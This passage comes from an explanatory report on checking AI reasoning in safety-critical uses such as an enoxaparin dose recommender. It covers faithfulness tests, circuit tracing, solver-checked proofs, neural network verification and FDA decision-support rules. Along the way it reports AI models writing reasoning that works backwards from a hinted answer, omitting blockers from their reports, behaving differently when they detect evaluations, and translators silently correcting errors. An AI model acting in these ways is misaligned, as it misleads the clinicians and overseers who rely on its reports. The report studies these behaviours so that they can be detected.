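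The pass mark suggested earlier for the dose recommender relies on a test of this kind, in which the clearance is lowered from 35 to 25. The developer can also raise it from 25 to 35. The 82-year-old woman's trace might list her clearance of 25 as the reason for one injection a day. If the model still recommends one a day when the clearance in her chart is changed to 35, the clearance did not determine the dose in the way stated in the trace.

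The developer has to make the new chart consistent. Hospitals commonly estimate clearance with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which uses age, weight, sex and blood creatinine. For a woman of 82 who weighs 60 kg, a clearance of 25 corresponds to a creatinine of about 1.6 mg/dL, and a clearance of 35 to about 1.2. If the developer edits the clearance but leaves the creatinine at 1.6, the model may justifiably keep the lower dose because the two values conflict. A doctor's note that mentions severe kidney disease would cause the same problem.

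The developer can also change facts that the trace treats as irrelevant. If the woman's trace correctly ignores her age, her dose should stay the same when her charted age is changed to 72, provided that the developer adjusts her creatinine to keep the clearance at 25. A change in dose would suggest that the model is applying the dosing rule for the heart attack that calls for less of the drug, even though she has a clot.

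Afolabi and colleagues ran a version of this test on their 100 medical questions. They asked each model for an answer with its reasons, then removed the reasons from the question one at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. They conclude that the stated reasons often did not produce the answer.

That conclusion is plausible, but the 10% figure is weak evidence for it. Exam questions often contain several signs of the same disease. A good doctor who suspects pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on the chest X-ray would still suspect it without the cough. A faithful trace can therefore list many reasons that could each be removed without changing the answer. Researchers would learn more by deciding in advance which removals should change the answer, then counting how often the model behaves as predicted.

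Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them, but this compares two rates with very different denominators. The improvement rate covers only the questions a model first got wrong, and ChatGPT had only eight of these. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points for all three models. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes the study as the closest existing attempt to test faithfulness in clinical reasoning, but notes that it was small and used only multiple-choice questions. There is still little evidence about faithfulness when models reason from long hospital charts.

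A correct answer does not show that the written reasoning produced it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several models on 150 medical exam questions and found that correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones. This may be because a model relies less on its written reasoning when it can answer without it. A hospital that checked only the traces of wrong doses might therefore overestimate how faithful the system's traces are overall.

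### Comparing the plan with the action

A trace can also end in a plan that the system does not carry out. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an Nvidia driving model that writes a short explanation of what it should do, such as slow down because there is a cyclist ahead, and then plans the car's path. One part of the model writes the explanation and another generates the path, so the path can differ from what the explanation says the car should do.

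To measure agreement, the developers converted each path into simple actions, such as slowing down or steering left, and compared these with the actions in the text. Rewarding agreement during training raised it by 37% in relative terms. A rise from 60% to 82% of cases, for example, would be a 37% gain, and the path would still differ from the text in nearly one case in five.

Agreement between the text and the car's path is useful evidence for requirement 7, since an engineer can at least rely on the text to describe what the car tried to do. It is much weaker evidence for requirement 5, because the model could choose a path from the camera images, write a matching explanation, and still score perfectly on the comparison. If the car slowed because of a shadow on the road, text about slowing for a cyclist would still agree with the path.

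A developer can combine this comparison with the earlier tests in a simulator, by removing the cyclist to see whether the car still slows down, or by replacing the text with "the road is clear, keep the current speed" to see whether the path changes. The second edit should change the path only if the model depends on its text more than on its cameras. That dependence would be dangerous on a real road, so a developer who wants the text to control the car has to consider what happens when the text is wrong.

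The comparison is simpler for the dose recommender because a program can check, for every patient, that the final order matches the end of the trace.

A related problem is that an agent that carries out many steps may leave something that went wrong out of its final report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". For a user who needs to know about the missing file, the omission is equally harmful whether or not the model intended to deceive.

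Hospitals can test whether a system reports an obstacle more easily than they can test for hidden influences, because they can create the obstacle themselves and know what the record should contain. A developer could disconnect the laboratory database during 500 test runs and count how often the recommender reports that it had no current kidney result. The log of tool calls shows that the request failed, so testers don't need to guess what happened inside the model. If the system fills in a normal clearance and carries on, the dose may be wrong and the pharmacist has no reason to question it.

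### Circuit tracing

The experiments so far test models without examining their internal workings. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, rather than how the model works. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that if a model takes a shortcut and writes a coherent trace that omits it, only access to the network's internals can reveal the shortcut.

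Circuit tracing, which researchers at Anthropic published in 2025, is a way to look for the path from input to output inside the network. The researchers first train a more readable substitute for parts of the network. It is made up of features, which are patterns of activity that tend to respond to something recognisable, such as "a number near 60". For a single prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer, and map the result. They then suppress some of the features in the original network and check whether its output changes as the map predicts.

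For the sum of 36 and 59 from the first section, the map contained one path that estimated the sum's rough size and another that worked out its last digit, which together gave 95. The model instead described the school method, which presumably appears many times in its training text.

Another of their examples is more relevant to reasoning traces, because the model wrote out its steps before it answered. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a suggested answer of 4. The model wrote a calculation with an intermediate value of 0.8, which led to 4. According to the map, it had found the 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer.

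A dose recommender could do something similar if a chart contained no weight and the doctor had written "80 mg?" in a note. The trace might give an estimated weight of 80 kg, multiply it by 1 mg per kilogram and arrive at 80 mg. Each step would follow from the one before, but the recommender would have chosen the weight only to justify the dose. Developers can test for this error without circuit tracing by changing the note to "60 mg?" and checking whether the estimated weight falls to 60 kg.

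Circuit tracing is far from ready for routine use in a hospital. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a short prompt could take a person hours to analyse, and the maps covered only part of the model's computation. A hospital chart may be thousands of times longer than a prompt such as "36 + 59". The method may still help researchers investigate a few important failures and discover kinds of shortcut that developers can then look for with faster tests.

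Barez and colleagues suggest reducing the work of testing by training a second model on pairs of reasoning traces for the same prompt. In each pair, one trace is what the first model used to produce its answer, and the other merely looks plausible. The second model would learn to tell them apart and could then screen new traces. It is not yet known whether it would learn anything more meaningful than differences in style.

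### When the model needs the written steps

Barez and colleagues conclude that a trace alone does not explain a model's decision. They call a trace causal if its steps measurably affect the answer, even if it leaves out other influences. This is a weaker standard than faithfulness. A causal trace would give a pharmacist some real influences to check, but no assurance that the list was complete.

The main reply builds on the evidence in the first section that traces are more dependable when the model needs the written steps. A person can add 3 and 4 without paper, but needs to write down intermediate results to multiply two six-digit numbers. A reader can learn a good deal from those results about how the person got the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace can be more faithful on a hard task for the same reason, and call for research into which tasks this applies to.

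*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* provides some support for this view. In small models (0.8 to 8 billion weights), an average of 55% of the reasoning steps were necessary in mathematics, but only 8% in judging sentiment. In the sentiment task, one sentence from the trace was enough to produce the answer 76% of the time. A model can often tell that a film review is negative from one phrase, whereas a mathematics problem may need several calculations in the right order.

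Chen and colleagues' results seem to contradict the reply, because both of their reasoning models mentioned hints less often on hard science questions than on easier general-knowledge ones. But a hint that gives away the answer makes even a hard question easy. The evaluation organisation METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), using some hints that were too complicated for the models to apply without working through them in writing. The traces nearly always showed the models using these complicated hints. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for influences that take several steps to act on, but it doesn't apply to simple ones, such as an old order with the dose already filled in.

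Developers can measure how much their system depends on its trace by comparing its usual answers with those it gives immediately, without writing a trace. If a dose recommender is right for 980 of 1,000 charts with a trace and 975 without one, it hardly depends on the written steps. The trace may still describe the dose correctly, but there is little reason to assume that the trace produced the dose. The result might be very different for a system that chooses between six diversion airports by runway length, fuel, weather and the aircraft's damage, say 900 correct answers with a trace and 500 without. A reviewer would then have better grounds for reading the steps closely.

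Even then, the trace might omit something that influenced the decision. The model could compare all six airports carefully and still prefer one because its name appeared often in the training data. The test result also depends on the model's ability. A task that one model can do only by writing out its reasoning may be easy enough for its successor to do without writing, so a developer who upgrades the model should repeat the test even if the new traces read better.

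### Influences that nobody tested

These tests can find only the influences that someone thought to try. Even if every old order, doctor's suggestion and misleading hint that a developer plants appears in the traces, the model could still be giving lower doses to patients on one ward. Chua and Evans acknowledge a similar limit in their work, which measures only whether models can describe the influence of cues.

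Developers can search more widely by removing parts of the chart that the trace does not mention and checking whether the dose changes. Removing one field at a time can miss an influence when two fields carry the same information. If both an old order and a discharge letter contain the previous dose, removing only one may have no effect. Testing combinations takes many more runs. A chart with 40 fields takes 40 runs if the developer removes one field at a time, 780 for every pair and 9,880 for every group of three.

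The hospital's own data is a better source of ideas. A developer can look for facts that often accompany a particular dose but aren't a medical reason for it, such as the ward, the prescribing doctor or the time of day. The model may have learned to use them as shortcuts, as the pneumonia model did with asthma. Reports of past medication errors can suggest further cues.

Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, discusses OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, and expects evaluations to become more misleading. An exam question with the answer written underneath is easy to recognise as artificial, so developers should use realistic charts and plant cues that could occur in them, such as an outdated order in its usual place.

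For the enoxaparin recommender, the split design makes the search much smaller, because the chart's other 37 fields can affect the dose only through the three values the rule engine receives. The developer can then focus on cues that might corrupt one of those values, such as an old kidney result quoted in a recent letter.

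## Checking the steps and the premises against the rules

Even a faithful record can contain a bad step or a false fact. Pharmacists catch some of these errors by reading the record, but they get tired, and some errors appear only when several rules interact. A computer can do part of this checking with formal logic, which can show whether a conclusion follows from the stated facts and rules. Formal logic can't show whether the facts are true or the rules are right, so those need separate checks.

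### How a solver checks a step

Engineers first write the safety rules in logic, so that each rule has exactly one meaning. For a patient with a clot, the enoxaparin label's rules on frequency become:

- If clearance is below 30, the number of injections a day is 1.
- If clearance is 30 or more, the number of injections a day is 2.

A program or a language model then translates the record into the same language. The sentence "she has a clot and her clearance is 25, so she needs one injection a day" becomes two premises (clot = true, clearance = 25) and a conclusion (injections = 1).

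The engineers pass all of this to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. They test the conclusion by adding its opposite, injections ≠ 1, and having the solver look for a patient who meets every condition. No such patient can exist because the first rule requires the number of injections to be 1, so the conclusion follows.

If the record had left out the clearance, the solver would have found a counterexample, a patient with a clearance of 50 and two injections a day. The step would then be unsupported, because its conclusion may be true but the record doesn't establish it. If the record had gone from a clearance of 25 to two injections a day, the solver would have found a contradiction.

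The rules must not conflict, because in logic anything follows from a contradiction. If someone adds a rule that every patient with a clot gets two injections a day, no patient with a clot and a clearance of 25 can satisfy all the rules, and the solver will "prove" that such a patient should get ten injections a day. Engineers can guard against this by first checking that the solver can find at least one patient who fits the premises and all the rules.

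The last step is to keep the proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) explains how such certificates work for true-or-false statements. A certificate lists statements that each follow from earlier ones by a simple check, and it ends in a contradiction. In one common format, every step also names the earlier statements it uses, in order. For the patient with a clearance of 25, the solver starts with four statements:

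1. She has a clot.
2. Her clearance is below 30.
3. If she has a clot and her clearance is below 30, she gets one injection a day.
4. She does not get one injection a day (the opposite of the conclusion).

The certificate needs only one line, "contradiction, from 1, 2, 3, 4". A checking program combines the first three statements to get one injection a day, then finds that this conflicts with the fourth. The program does not need to search, so it can be small enough for engineers to verify completely. They then don't have to trust the solver, which is a much larger program and may contain bugs.

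### Proof-carrying code

This division of labour goes back to proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula presented in 1997. He wanted a computer to run a stranger's program safely. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for instance that the program may read only certain parts of the memory. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the receiver checks the proof before running the program. The supplier has to find the proof, which can be hard.

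A dose recommender could similarly attach a proof to each order, showing that the dose follows from the hospital's rules and the patient's recorded facts. But each proof would cover only one patient, whereas Necula's proofs covered everything a program might do. Programs are also already written in a formal language, while doctors and language models mostly write prose, which someone has to translate first.

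### Checking a language model's reasoning

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to reasoning traces. A language model translates each step into logic, and a solver checks it against the steps already accepted. If the step neither follows from them nor contradicts them, the language model looks for a missing premise in the source documents or in common sense, and the solver checks whether that premise is enough. The system returns either a list of premises that support the whole trace or a list of steps that failed. A step fails if it contradicts earlier ones, if the model finds no adequate premise, or if the model cannot translate it.

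In their main example, a trace includes the step that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 years old in 2023. This doesn't follow from the birth year alone, so the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Feng and colleagues write that the solver would have found a contradiction if the step had been "at most 15". But their premise doesn't rule out that Charlie is 15 or younger, so the solver would only find the step unsupported. Even specialists can misjudge what a short formula implies, which is a good reason to use a solver.

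They tested the system on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and questions about tax law. The column for failed traces below is calculated from their other figures.

| Task | Traces that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers among those that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

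A pass is good evidence that the answer is right for logic puzzles, but hardly any evidence for biomedical questions, where the answers were correct almost as often when the trace failed. The failed traces may still have had real flaws, since bad reasoning can lead to a right answer. But a pharmacist who saw a warning on three out of four recommendations would soon stop reading the warnings. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and current models would probably translate more steps successfully.

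Feng and colleagues also let the model revise traces that had failed. In one version of the test, the share of biomedical traces that passed rose from 25.3% to 33.4%, while the share of correct answers rose only from 81.4% to 82.0%. The revisions mostly produced better arguments for the same answers. A developer who lets a dose recommender rewrite its record until the solver accepts it could end up with a valid argument unrelated to how the system chose the dose. The hospital should therefore also store the first version of the record.

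The premises were another source of error. A second language model classified 87.3% of the premises attributed to biomedical documents as supported by those documents. If each trace needs five such premises and the errors are independent, about half the traces will contain at least one unsupported premise. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their system proves only that the translated steps follow from the translated premises.

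### Translation errors

Translation is the weakest step, because a solver can give a correct answer about the wrong formula. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes translations that do not run from translations that run but have the wrong meaning. Those that do not run are less of a problem because the failure is visible.

Giving the translator more attempts mainly helps it avoid translations that the computer rejects. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), models that could use tools and correct themselves produced more translations that the computer accepted, but no more correct translations. Adding irrelevant material to the input made the results worse, which is discouraging for translating hospital charts.

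A common translation mistake is to drop a condition that an earlier sentence set. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) reports this mistake in reasoning about computer programs. In a dosing record, the first sentence might limit the discussion to patients with a clot, and the fourth might give the dose as 1 mg/kg. If the translator processes the fourth sentence without the first, it produces a dosing rule for all patients, including the older heart attack patients who need a lower dose. Such an error can make the solver reject a good step or accept a bad one.

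The most worrying translation mistake for safety is correcting an error that should have been preserved. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors, and had a language model alter each step slightly to make it false. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and another program tried to prove or refute each translation. If the program proved the translation of an altered step, the translator had probably removed the error.

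In one case the researchers made a step false by changing a 45 to a 51. The step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, but the translator declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies that equation, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. When given the original step, the same translator correctly allowed x to be any real number.

All four purpose-built translators often made silent corrections. Goedel, the best of them on correct steps, made them most often on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training rewards these translators for producing provable statements, which is useful to a mathematician but defeats the purpose of a check. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, made silent corrections much less often.

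The researchers also repeated the test on the specialised translators with errors inserted by a simple text-editing program. On the harder sets, the share of altered steps that Goedel's translation made provable was 9 to 11 percentage points higher than with the subtler errors, so its rate on the simple errors must be at least 9 to 11%. However, a few of these edits left the step true, such as changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd". Goedel was the only specialised translator that produced usable output for more than 90% of the steps on all three harder sets.

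These are rates for mathematics, and a hospital would have to measure its own by planting errors in records and counting how many remain after translation. For example, suppose that 200 of 10,000 dosing records contain an invalid step, and that the translator silently corrects 10% of the invalid records and introduces an error into 5% of the valid ones. The check then flags 180 invalid records and 490 valid ones, so almost three in four warnings are false. It also passes 20 invalid records, so the invalid share falls from 2% of all records to about 0.2% of those that pass. This makes the check a useful filter, but passing it does not prove that a record is valid.

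Developers can reduce the problem by translating each record several times, using the solver to check whether the versions are logically equivalent, and sending any disagreement to a person. This won't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. A better remedy is to have the dose recommender fill in fixed fields for diagnosis, weight, clearance, dose and frequency, which an ordinary program can convert into logic without interpreting any prose. The language model can still put a wrong value in a field, but a pharmacist can compare five values with the chart more easily than proofread a formula.

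### Checking the rules for every possible patient

Solvers can also check a whole set of rules before anyone uses it. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) compares ways of doing this on CIV-Bench, a collection of 832 clinical rule sets and state machines. Each state machine models a course of care, in which a visit can move the patient from one state to another, such as from "needs housing help" to "resolved". Each item comes with a safety property, such as that the rules never recommend two drugs that are dangerous together. The property fails in 612 items and holds in 220. The researchers established this by checking every input or every reachable state, without using a solver.

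| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 612 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, as judge | 602 | 11 | 30.2 seconds |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 0 | 0.004 seconds |

Random tests missed 43 violations because some appear only when many conditions coincide. If one input in 10,000 triggers a violation, 1,000 random inputs will include such an input less than 10% of the time. In 27 of the missed cases, the rules dropped something such as an unmet social need or a patient's stated preference only after a particular sequence of visits. Three doctors who examined 30 of the items also missed some violations. By majority vote they found 16 of 20, but only one of the four that depended on six conditions at once.

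The solver's perfect score is unsurprising, since the researchers built the items to be small enough for a solver to decide. GPT-5.5 did just as well. But when the solver returns "safe", it has ruled out an unsafe result for every possible input, whereas GPT-5.5 was right on these 832 items and might be wrong on the next. The solver's guarantee also depends on the software working correctly. During the study, the researchers found that their program was reporting some items as safe when the solver had run out of time. Requiring a certificate would expose that kind of bug, because a solver that has run out of time cannot produce a proof.

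In one item, a safety rule blocked a drug that would be dangerous for a patient on a blood thinner, but a higher-priority rule allowed it again. Someone who read only the safety rule would have thought the patient was protected.

For the enoxaparin recommender in its split design, engineers could use the solver to search for any patient with a clot and a clearance below 30 to whom the rule engine gives two injections a day. If none exists, they have a proof that the rule engine never makes this error for any age, weight and creatinine value in the declared range. The proof does not cover the language model that reads the chart. ISO (2026) includes formal methods such as this, along with simulation and evaluation, in draft guidance on verifying and validating AI systems.

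### A valid dose from an old blood test

The rule engine needs a clearance. For a woman, the Cockcroft–Gault formula is:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight × 0.85 ÷ (72 × creatinine)

Age is in years, weight in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. The factor of 0.85 applies only to women. The woman in the example is 82 and weighs 60 kg, so the top of the fraction is 58 × 60 × 0.85 = 2,958.

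| | Today's creatinine | Creatinine from March |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.8 mg/dL | 1.2 mg/dL |
| Calculation | 2,958 ÷ 129.6 | 2,958 ÷ 86.4 |
| Clearance | 22.8 mL/min | 34.2 mL/min |
| Rule that applies | Below 30: once a day | 30 or more: every 12 hours |
| Dose | 60 mg once a day | 60 mg every 12 hours |
| Daily total | 60 mg | 120 mg |

Both derivations are valid, and a solver would approve either one. The second doubles her daily dose because a single premise is nine months out of date. Some obvious checks on that premise would miss the error:

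| Check on the premise | Result for the value of 1.2 | Catches the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the value physically plausible? | Yes, it is an ordinary result | No |
| Does it match the source? | Yes, the laboratory reported 1.2 for her in March | No |
| Is it recent enough? | No, it is nine months old | Yes |
| Is there a newer result? | Yes, 1.8 from this morning | Yes |
| Would a small change alter the dose? | Yes, the dose changes at about 1.37 | Yes, as a warning |

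The check for a small change works even if the laboratory has no newer result. A 14% rise in her creatinine, from 1.2 to 1.37, is enough to bring her clearance down to 30, and kidney function can easily change that much in nine months. An old value would matter much less for a patient whose clearance came out at 90.

Engineers can write the time limit into the rules, so that a creatinine result supports a dose only if the sample is less than, say, two days old. The solver then marks the step from March's value to today's dose as unsupported, and the system has to request a new test. Doctors have to choose the limit, because kidney function changes faster in some patients than in others.

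A recent result can mislead too, because the formula assumes that creatinine is stable. If her kidneys started to fail yesterday, creatinine is still building up in her blood, and this morning's value makes her kidneys look healthier than they are. The record should therefore list "The creatinine is stable" as another premise. A program can compare the last two results and warn a doctor if they differ widely.

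Her weight deserves as much attention as her creatinine because the system uses it twice. If the chart gives 80 kg instead of 60, her clearance is 30.4 even with today's creatinine, just above the threshold. The dose per injection also rises to 80 mg, so she would get 160 mg a day instead of 60. An age ten years too low would give a clearance of 26.8 and leave the dose unchanged. Engineers can vary each premise this way to see which ones most need a second source.

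### When the rule is wrong or missing

Solvers are good at finding gaps between rules. If one rule covers clearance "below 30" and another covers clearance "above 30", a solver can show that a patient whose clearance is exactly 30 gets no dose. It can also find patients for whom two rules give different doses.

These checks would not have found the mistake in the hospital specification from the first section, which left out the lower dose for some older heart attack patients. The specification's general rule of 1 mg/kg covers those patients too, so there is no gap to find, and every order for them would come with a valid proof of the wrong dose.

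To catch this, the hospital needs a second statement of the rules from someone who did not write the first. Two pharmacists could each turn the drug label into rules without consulting each other, and the solver could search for any possible patient who would get different doses under the two versions. If only one pharmacist remembered the exception, the solver would quickly find an 80-year-old with a heart attack. It would find nothing if both forgot it.

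CIV-Bench demonstrated the value of stating a safety property separately from the rules it checks. It encoded three published guidelines as rules, stated the safety property for each separately, and then introduced a realistic copying error. In the guideline on severe high blood pressure in pregnancy, a patient needs urgent treatment if either the upper or the lower reading passes its limit. The faulty version required both. The solver produced an example of a patient with one dangerously high reading whom the rules left untreated. It found this case only because the separate property still contained the correct "or". If both had contained the same mistake, the solver would have certified the faulty rules.

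Some rules are missing because nobody thought the system would need them. For example, doctors should not give enoxaparin to someone with active major bleeding. If neither the dosing rules nor the safety property mentions bleeding, the system can prove that 60 mg is the right dose for such a patient. Past incidents and experienced staff are the best sources of missing rules, because these rules can't be derived from the ones already on the list.

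### Proofs about neural networks

A creatinine value comes from a laboratory with a known method, but the premise "no pedestrian ahead" usually comes from a neural network. If that premise is false, a vehicle can hit someone even when its planner makes no reasoning errors. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks directly, at least when the networks have few inputs and each input has a clear meaning.

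The classic example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of its experimental neural networks with a solver they designed for the purpose. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the test set, which researchers still use. The set has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the two aircraft (such as the distance between them) and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. One of the ten properties is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that there is no conflict. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

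These networks are hard to verify because each neuron can be in one of two states. It passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. With 300 neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, a number with 91 digits. Solvers calculate bounds to avoid checking most of them.

A tiny network has two neurons and one input x between −1 and 1. One neuron receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. Each neuron can output at most 1, so the sum can't exceed 2. This bound is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5, so the solver splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or positive, the second neuron outputs zero and the sum is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs zero and the sum is −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case can reach 1.5, so the proof is complete. Modern solvers apply the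 same method to much larger networks and split only where the bounds are too loose.

Neural network verification tools have become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track within the time limits. The second-place tool, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108. But eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner had one such case, and the worst tool, which had a late bug, had 955. The organisers can't always know the right answer, so if a tool wrongly reports that a network is safe and no other tool finds a counterexample, the error may go unnoticed.

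Certificates would help here too. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists needs a proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form of such a proof, a tree that records each split and gives a short proof for each case. For the tiny network, the tree has two branches. On the branch where x is positive, the proof combines the facts that the sum equals x, that x is at most 1, and that a counterexample would need a sum of at least 1.5. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the numbers in such proofs as exact fractions, so that a simple program can check them without rounding errors.

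According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the number of splits in the trees can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* reports that removing facts the proof never uses makes the trees 37% to 82% smaller, but the original verification takes 7% to 20% longer. The competition does not yet require certificates for claims of safety, though its organisers hope to require them eventually.

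Many of these tools model networks in exact arithmetic, but a real network runs on a chip that rounds. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. Engineers therefore need to verify the converted version of an aircraft's onboard network on the hardware that will run it, or prove the property with enough margin to allow for rounding errors.

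Size is the other limit. The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, and some of its test problems change only a few pixels of a picture. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, are especially hard to verify, so the two in one set of image problems were kept to fewer than 80,000 weights each. The language model that reads the woman's chart probably has many billions of weights, and a proof about it is far beyond current methods.

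### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian in pixels

A solver, however fast, needs a property to prove. In ACAS Xu, engineers can write "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of angle, heading and speed. A camera image consists of millions of brightness values, and no set of ranges for them means "pedestrian". The definition would have to include a child half hidden by a parked van, a person in a wheelchair and someone in a bulky costume at night, but exclude a life-size poster of a person. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes supervised learning as using examples to approximate a function that nobody can easily program. If engineers could define a pedestrian in pixels, they could program that definition into the car and would not need the network.

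Researchers instead prove that small changes to a given picture do not alter the result. In one competition problem, the brightness of every pixel may change by up to 1/255 of the full range, and the network must still classify the picture correctly. In another, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such proofs rule out some strange failures, but a pedestrian who takes one step changes the brightness of thousands of pixels by far more than 1/255. The proofs also depend on a correct label for the original picture.

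Another approach uses a second neural network to generate the pictures. In one set of competition problems, the generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, and four more numbers control the surroundings. The solver checks whether the network under test estimates the distance correctly for every picture the generator can draw within a certain range. This covers much more variety than small changes in brightness, but someone still has to show that real roads look like the generator's pictures.

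Developers can also write rules about how the network's outputs change over time, without defining anything in terms of pixels. In Tempe, Uber's software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again. Real objects don't change like this, so a rule could treat any object as a possible obstacle after two changes of class within two seconds. That rule would have applied 4.2 seconds before the impact. However, it is easy to write after the crash, and developers would have to test how often it makes a car brake unnecessarily. It also wouldn't help a pedestrian whom the network never detects or consistently classifies as a shadow.

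The premise "no pedestrian ahead" has to rest on measured error rates, which apply only in conditions similar to those tested. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, a planner that provably brakes for every pedestrian the detector reports will still fail to brake for that one. A second sensor such as radar can lower the miss rate, but not when a parked van hides the pedestrian from both sensors.

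## Human reviewers and automatic safety limits

Some wrong decisions will get past every check described so far, for example because a detector misses a pedestrian or a valid derivation starts from an old blood test. A person who reviews the decision, or an automatic limit that blocks outputs outside a safe range, can still stop the error before it does harm. Reasoning records are mostly meant for the reviewer.

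### The US rule on reviewable recommendations

A US law of December 2016 removed some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, so the FDA's device requirements do not apply to it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current final guidance on that exemption. The FDA (2026) lists four conditions from the law, and software must meet all of them:

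1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

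The enoxaparin recommender probably meets the first two. The FDA treats a single laboratory result, such as a creatinine value, as medical information and the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern.

The third condition is harder to judge. Software fails it by giving a specific treatment directive, and "60 mg once a day" looks like one. But the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of the FDA's examples, software whose advice on using a drug matches the current label, also favours the recommender. However, a doctor could treat the woman's clot with a different blood thinner, so the developer should ask the FDA before relying on the enforcement policy or the example.

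For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends telling clinicians who the software is for, which inputs it needs, and how its makers developed and validated it. The output should also flag missing or unexpected values in the individual patient's data. The most important information should come first, because too much detail makes review harder.

One example in the guidance is software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. It remains a device because doctors cannot tell which inputs it used, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the suggestion.

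These recommendations do not include a test of faithfulness, so the displayed variables may not be the ones that determined the dose. The FDA says developers may need usability testing in some cases, but the legal condition concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do. A developer could therefore try to satisfy that condition without measuring how many errors doctors catch.

### Decisions with too little time for review

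Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth condition in the FDA's view, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis. The guidance contains several pairs of similar uses that fall on different sides of this line:

| Can avoid device requirements if it meets the other conditions | Remains a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart attacks and strokes | Predicts that risk for the next 24 hours |
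| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Warns of low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin, a heart drug | Identifies likely digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote |

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the FDA previously dealt with time pressure under the third condition. Moving it to the fourth doesn't change the agency's overall approach, and the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision becomes time-critical. It is unclear, for example, whether treating an acute clot qualifies, because the doctor should act promptly but usually has a few minutes to check a dose.

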